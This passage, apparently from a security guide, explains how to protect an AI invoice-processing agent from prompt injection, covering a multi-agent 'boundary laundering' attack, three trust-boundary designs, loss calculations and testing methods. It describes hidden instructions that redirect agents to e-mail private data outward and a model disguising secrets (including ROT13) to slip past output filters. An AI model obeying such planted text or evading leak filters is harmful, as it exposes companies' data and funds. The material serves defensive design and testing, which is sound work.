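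Giving each agent its own copy of CaMeL doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a main agent could call a database agent and a messaging agent. A user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The researchers had put an instruction in the database to e-mail the applicants' details to an outside address.

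The main agent and the database agent followed their original plans. But the main agent wrote the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's privileged model read the hidden instruction and added the e-mail to its plan. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when one agent passes it to another.

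Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request one agent sends another into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so the main agent has to send the summary as a variable. The receiving agent can use the variable without its privileged model reading the contents.

The researchers tested five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked tasks per model and no policies in place.

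| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that succeeded against individual copies of CaMeL used boundary laundering. Even without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks, so the benchmark can't show how much the separation would add to a strong model's own resistance. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5 might still fail against attacks that adapt to it.

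Multi-CaMeL does not prevent a false value from determining which branch runs. It also inherits the errors in CaMeL's label tracking, and it covers only systems where each agent takes requests from a single parent. Agents that share memory or message one another freely would need further rules.

### The cost of separation

Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured how CaMeL affects performance on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. Giving each agent CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, and less than one point greater with multi-CaMeL. Stronger models seem to write plans that cover more possibilities, so the loss may keep shrinking.

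Most of the failures occurred because an agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data, whereas an ordinary agent can add a step when it needs one. In some cases, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a different machine or period. The main agent's program did not detect the mismatch and continued. An invoice program could make the same mistake if it searched for one order and received another, so it should check that the order number matches.

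Separation also usually needs extra model calls. A system like CaMeL uses one call to write the plan and at least one more to read the invoice, and failed plans require further calls. In *LACUNA*, which checks code before running it, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the code the model wrote for a set of research questions, and the system averaged 0.7 retries per question. In another test by Zhao and colleagues, the system still completed 76.0% of 392 tasks, about as many as an ordinary agent. Li and colleagues found that CaMeL can also take much longer to run.

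The engineering work may be a bigger burden than the computing. Developers have to describe the exact format of every tool's output, because the privileged model writes code to handle results it will never see. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, which Willison considers difficult even for security specialists. In 2023 he called his own two-model proposal "pretty bad", partly because a single mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

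Geambasu and colleagues propose spreading this effort over many users. Agents would choose from a shared store of workflows that developers, or teams of AI agents, had already designed and tested, including against attacks, instead of writing a new plan for every request. The researchers present this as a hypothesis, and a workflow general enough for many users may be harder to secure.

Reusing a program makes more sense inside one company, where the accounts department checks every invoice in nearly the same way. A developer can write the program once and test it on old invoices and forgeries. The company then needs a model only to read each invoice and fill in the fields, not to write a plan. Invoices that don't fit the program, such as a bill that covers two orders, can go to the clerk.

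## Trust boundaries for one deployment, worked through

The design of the invoice agent determines what a thief can achieve with a forged invoice. Three designs are worth comparing:

- The extractor passes an invoice's text to a model, which advises a clerk.
- The same model can also search the company's e-mail and send messages.
- A quarantined reader returns typed fields, such as an amount and an order number, and ordinary code checks them against the purchase order.

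In all three, the extractor runs offline with read-only access, in a fresh container for each invoice, and the model keeps no memory between invoices. Data passes from the file to the extractor, then to a model, then to a person or program, and finally to the payment system. At each handoff the company needs to know who could have written the data, what checks it and what could still go wrong.

### A model that advises a clerk

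| Handoff | Who could have written the data | What checks it | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| File to extractor | The supplier, or anyone else who can send the company a PDF | Nothing checks the content, but the container limits what a hostile file can do | The file crashes the extractor, or takes it over and falsifies the text |
| Extractor to model | The same people | A scanner, if the company uses one | Hidden instructions or false statements mislead the model |
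| Model to clerk | The model, under the influence of the invoice | Nothing checks the content, but plain-text display keeps images from loading | The clerk reads a false recommendation |
| Clerk to payment | The clerk, who may copy the account from the invoice | The clerk's own judgment | The company pays the thief |

The strongest control protects the first handoff, but the company sends the money at the last one. The company can fix this without changing the agent by having the payment system take the bank account from the supplier record and accept a new account only after a second employee has confirmed it by phone. A clerk who believes the forged invoice then still can't send money to the thief's account.

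### The same model with e-mail

A developer might add e-mail tools so that the model can look up a price change or ask a supplier for a missing order number. These tools add three handoffs, but the file and its text reach the model as before, and the clerk still makes the payment.

| Handoff | Who could have written the data | What checks it | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox to model | Anyone who knows an address at the company | A spam filter, which may miss a plausible business message | A thief misleads the model without sending an invoice |
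| Model to search tool | The model | The permissions of the mail account | The model retrieves private messages unrelated to the invoice |
| Model to recipient | The model | Nothing, unless the company restricts recipients | Private mail reaches the thief, or a false message goes out from the company's own address |

The agent now fails the combination rules, and it can also create false evidence. A hostile invoice could lead the model to e-mail the clerk from a genuine company address with the false claim that a colleague has confirmed Harrow Paper's new account.

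One possible defense is a filter that searches outgoing messages for confidential data. Rahman and Kim tested such filters by asking GPT-4o to disguise a secret before sending it. Without a filter, attacks using plain text and five simple disguises succeeded 56.7% of the time. A filter that looked for the exact secret lowered this only to 50.0%. A filter that undid those disguises before searching stopped all of these attacks, but it missed all 20 leaks that used ROT13, a code that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, because the researchers had not written it to undo that code.

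A list of permitted recipients avoids this problem because the software never has to recognize the secret. If the list contains only legitimate recipients, the thief gains nothing by disguising the secret in a new code. But here the thief has broken into Harrow's mailbox, and Harrow's address would be on any sensible list of suppliers. The company should therefore let the model write to suppliers only in drafts that a clerk reads and sends.

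### A reader that returns typed fields

In the third design, the reader has no tools and returns only an order number, an invoice number, an amount, a date and the bank account printed on the invoice. The code then decides whether to pay:

1. It looks up the order number, and holds the invoice if the order isn't open or the goods haven't arrived.
2. It finds the supplier for that order in the company's own records, and holds the invoice if the printed account differs from the one on file.
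3. It holds the invoice if the amount differs from the order price by more than 2%.
4. It pays the account on file and closes the order in the same step, so that a second invoice for the order can't trigger another payment.

A clerk reviews any invoice that the code holds.

| Handoff | Who could have written the data | What checks it | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| File to extractor | The supplier or a thief | The container's limits | An exploited extractor falsifies the text of this invoice |
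| Extractor to reader | The same people | Nothing has to, because the reader has no tools | The reader follows the thief's instructions |
| Reader to code | The reader, under the influence of the invoice | Field types, order status, account and amount | False values that pass every check |
| Company records to code | Employees who can edit orders and suppliers | The company's rules for changing those records | A false account already in the record |
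| Code to payment | The code | One payment per order, to the account on file | An overpayment of up to 2%, or an early payment |

The forged Harrow invoice fails at the second step. If the thief makes the reader return Harrow's real account, the worst outcome is that Harrow gets paid slightly too much or too early. The code will then hold Harrow's own invoice because the order is closed.

A thief would do better to attack the supplier record, for example by phoning an employee and posing as Harrow. Companies faced this kind of fraud before they had agents, and restricting the reader does not prevent it.

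Rahman and Kim also tested a separation like this one. One model planned the action without seeing the hostile page, and another summarized the page without having the secret. None of 80 disguised attacks obtained the secret, and nine of ten summaries of clean pages were still useful. Rahman and Kim point out that the result follows largely from the design, since a reader can't leak a secret that it never had. Likewise, the invoice reader can't leak company mail that it never had.

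### The annual risk and the size of a loss

For the next calculations, we assume that the company receives 50,000 invoices a year, that 1 in 500 is hostile, and that each hostile invoice has a 0.1% chance of misleading the model. That makes 100 hostile invoices a year. By the formula for repeated attempts, the chance that at least one of them misleads the model is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

The 0.1% is roughly the rate that Anthropic reported for single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, on a benchmark that did not include this company's invoices. The 1 in 500 is a guess and may be too high. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that relatively few incidents had been recorded, although practitioners again ranked prompt injection first in a 2026 list from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes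 security guidance. However, records leave out any attack that the victim never noticed. The table shows how much the answer depends on both guesses.

| Hostile invoices a year | 0.1% success rate | 1% success rate | 5% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1 in 5,000) | 1.0% | 9.6% | 40% |
| 100 (1 in 500) | **9.5%** | 63% | 99% |
| 500 (1 in 100) | 39% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

The formula treats the invoices as independent, but a thief who finds a wording that works will probably use it again. Successes would then come in clusters, with more years free of fraud and more losses in the bad years. The average would still be 100 × 0.1% = 0.1 successes a year, or one every ten years.

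If the model in the second design also reads 100 hostile e-mails a year, and attacks succeed at the same rate, the annual chance of at least one successful attack rises from 9.5% to about 18%. A successful attack could also expose any message the model can search, and rules about payments don't limit that loss.

In the first design, the clerk might catch some false recommendations. In Anthropic's experiment with coding approvals, testers rejected 13.6% of dangerous requests. If the clerk did no better, the annual chance of a bad payment would fall only from 9.5% to 8.3%. Clerks handling payments may well be more careful than the testers, but the company would have to measure this.

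#### What the 2% rule limits

Suppose every order is for €10,000. In the first design, one successful attack can send the full amount to a thief if the clerk copies the account from the invoice. In the third, the code pays only the account on file, up to €10,200, so the company can overpay by at most €200 on the order.

The rule greatly reduces the loss from each successful attack, but the reader is just as easy to mislead. The success rate is still 0.1% per hostile invoice, and the annual chance of at least one success is still 9.5%. With one success every ten years on average, the expected loss falls from €1,000 a year to at most €20. Even if all 100 hostile invoices succeeded, the company would overpay by no more than €20,000, compared with €1 million in the first design.

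The limit also makes the choice of model less critical. If the company used a cheap reader that hostile text misled 5% of the time, about five attacks a year would succeed and the company would lose at most €1,000 in total. That equals the average loss in the first design, which uses a model that is misled one-fiftieth as often.

These figures depend on taking the account from the supplier record. If the code paid the account printed on the invoice, the same 2% rule would let the thief collect €10,200. The figures also depend on closing the order after payment, because otherwise the thief could submit the invoice repeatedly.

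The 2% allowance also creates a risk unrelated to prompt injection. A dishonest supplier can print €10,200 on every invoice, and the reader will report the amount correctly. With 500 such orders a year, the supplier could collect an extra €100,000. The code should add up each supplier's overcharges and alert a clerk when the total passes a set limit. The company could instead remove the allowance, but the clerk would then have to review every honest invoice with a small difference in freight or rounding.

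### Testing the boundaries

#### Paired files

To measure how often hostile text misleads the model, a tester can make two versions of each invoice that differ only in that text. For the Harrow fraud, both versions should contain the new bank account, but only one should contain the hidden sentences. The correct answer to both is to hold the invoice. The attack succeeds if the model recommends holding the clean version and paying the poisoned one. If the clean version had the old account, the tester couldn't tell whether the hidden sentences or the new account had changed the answer.

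The files should go through the real extractor, because extractors differ in how they handle white text, comments and form fields. They should also go to the same model the company uses, with the same instructions. If the extractor, model or instructions change, the company should test again.

#### Marker secrets

A marker secret is a made-up value whose only purpose is to reveal a leak. To test the e-mail agent, the company could put a false account number in a message that no invoice task requires, then replace the e-mail tool with a mock version that records messages without sending them. Rahman and Kim's test agent worked this way, so no real secret could leak.

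The tester should treat any message to an unexpected recipient as a failure, whatever it contains, because searching the recorded messages for the marker could miss an encoded copy. GPT-4o correctly produced five of the six encodings that Rahman and Kim asked for.

Markers are also useful in live systems. After Anthropic's researchers tricked an employee into running a malicious prompt, they shared the prompt in the company's Slack. Someone there pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, so Anthropic added a marker to the thread that would let its staff notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

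#### Components that use the output

The code that checks the reader's fields needs its own tests, without a model. OWASP recommends treating the model as an untrusted user when testing trust boundaries and access controls. For the invoice code, the tester can enter values that a fully misled reader might return:

- an amount 2.01% above the order price, a negative amount, or an amount in another currency
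- an account that differs from the one on file by a single digit
- an order number that belongs to another supplier, or to a closed order
- two invoices for the same order, submitted at the same moment

Code gives the same result for the same input and state, so a few tests on either side of each limit reveal more than hundreds of repeated runs. The last case is an exception because it depends on timing.

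*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes a review that only records a rejection from one that prevents the action. The tester should therefore reject a payment and check that the bank never receives it. Jarmak also tests boundaries in both directions, which here means checking that the invoice code pays honest invoices as well as holding forged ones. Code that held every invoice would still pass the tests that use forged ones.

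In the first design the clerk uses the output, so the company should test the clerk too. The company can occasionally insert a false recommendation, with payment disabled, and record how often a clerk catches it.

#### What 300 failures can establish

Suppose a tester runs 300 attacks on the model and none succeeds. If the true success rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. Rahman and Kim use the two-sided Wilson interval, which gives upper limits of 1.9% for no successes in 200 trials and about 1.3% for none in 300.

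An upper bound of 1% doesn't support the assumed rate of 0.1%. With 100 hostile invoices a year, a 1% success rate means a 63% annual chance of at least one successful attack. The tester would need about 3,000 trials without a success to bring the upper bound down to 0.1%. The €200 limit needs no such sample, because the code enforces it whatever the success rate is.

The bound also applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. Rahman and Kim's bound of 1.9%, for example, came from openly worded attacks, and their disguised requests succeeded far more often.

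A tester can try many pretexts for getting an agent to send a secret and still miss the ones that work. Rahman and Kim wrote pages using 13 new pretexts, such as calling the secret a request number or a cache key, and all 130 attempts failed. When they put four similar labels into a page that had already worked as an attack, 10 of 40 attempts succeeded. A tester should therefore start with published attacks that have worked on similar agents and adapt them to invoices.

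Repeating one attack many times adds less information than trying different ones. If the 300 trials are ten wordings run 30 times each, the tester has sampled only ten wordings. If those ten were a random sample and none worked, the 95% upper bound on the share of wordings that work would be about 26%.

### What official guidance asks for

#### The joint government guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is guidance on AI agents written with CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, the US National Security Agency, and the national cybersecurity centers of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced it on May 1.

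One of its scenarios resembles the e-mail design. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, e-mail and contracts. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, then uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. The agencies call this a confused deputy and blame the agent's excessive permissions, among other weaknesses. A review that approved the tool because it was low-risk would have missed this danger.

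Several of the recommendations match the third design closely:

| The guidance asks for | In the third design | What the company still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Controls wherever information enters or leaves the system | A check or a restriction at each handoff | Which check is strong enough at each point |
| Validation of tool responses, to prevent malicious or unsafe instructions | Typed fields, which can't hold a sentence | Which fields to allow |
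| Separate roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator" | The reader extracts values and the code pays | Which decisions each role may make |
| Confirmation of critical facts against multiple sources | The code compares the invoice with the order and supplier record | Which facts are critical, and who may edit the records |
| Approval points set by designers or operators, not by the agent | The code sends exceptions to a clerk | The 2% allowance and any limit on total spending |

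The guidance makes no exception for tools that are offline or read-only. An extractor's output would need validation like any other tool's.

It also recommends having redundant agents check one another's outputs, although the same hidden sentence may mislead both.

The agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but they also describe controls for high-stakes actions, including human approval on top of agreement among several agents. They leave each organization to classify its agents' actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Paying a supplier is hard to call low-risk, so someone applying the guidance strictly would reject the e-mail design and probably have doubts about the first design. The third design arguably has no agent, because the model that reads the invoices calls no tools and the code makes the decision. This fits the agencies' advice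 to consider other solutions for repetitive work. The company could also ask its largest suppliers to submit invoices as structured data, so that no model would have to read them.

The guidance sets no acceptable success rate and no minimum number of trials. It says reliable validation is "nearly impossible" because existing tests can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. Until methods improve, it advises organizations to expect unexpected behavior and to prioritize reversibility and containment over efficiency. A loss limit in code fits that advice better than a low success rate in a test.

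#### OWASP's advice

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* recommends treating the model like any other user and validating its responses before they reach backend functions. For the invoice company, this means handling the reader's fields as if a stranger had typed them into a web form. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial Intelligence Insecure Output Handling* explains that trusting a model's output can give users indirect access to functions they should not control. Without the checks in the third design, every supplier would have indirect access to the payment system.

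Y-Security's *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet* reproduces OWASP's advice to treat all external data entering the model as untrusted, including retrieved documents. It also suggests using separate model calls to validate or summarize untrusted content. The company should do this only with restricted fields, as in the third design.

The Isle of Man center distinguishes improper output handling from overreliance, in which people trust a model too much. In the first design, validating and encoding the output would keep the clerk's browser safe but would not catch a wrong recommendation to pay, because "pay" is a valid output.

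The 2026 list puts prompt injection first, sensitive information disclosure second, excessive agency third and improper output handling last, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. In the announcement from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says expert opinion and incident records agree most clearly on excessive agency, which means giving an agent more power than it should have. That supports removing the e-mail tool first. But the ranking covers all kinds of applications, and a company that has already removed the tool should focus mostly on how its payment code handles the reader's output.
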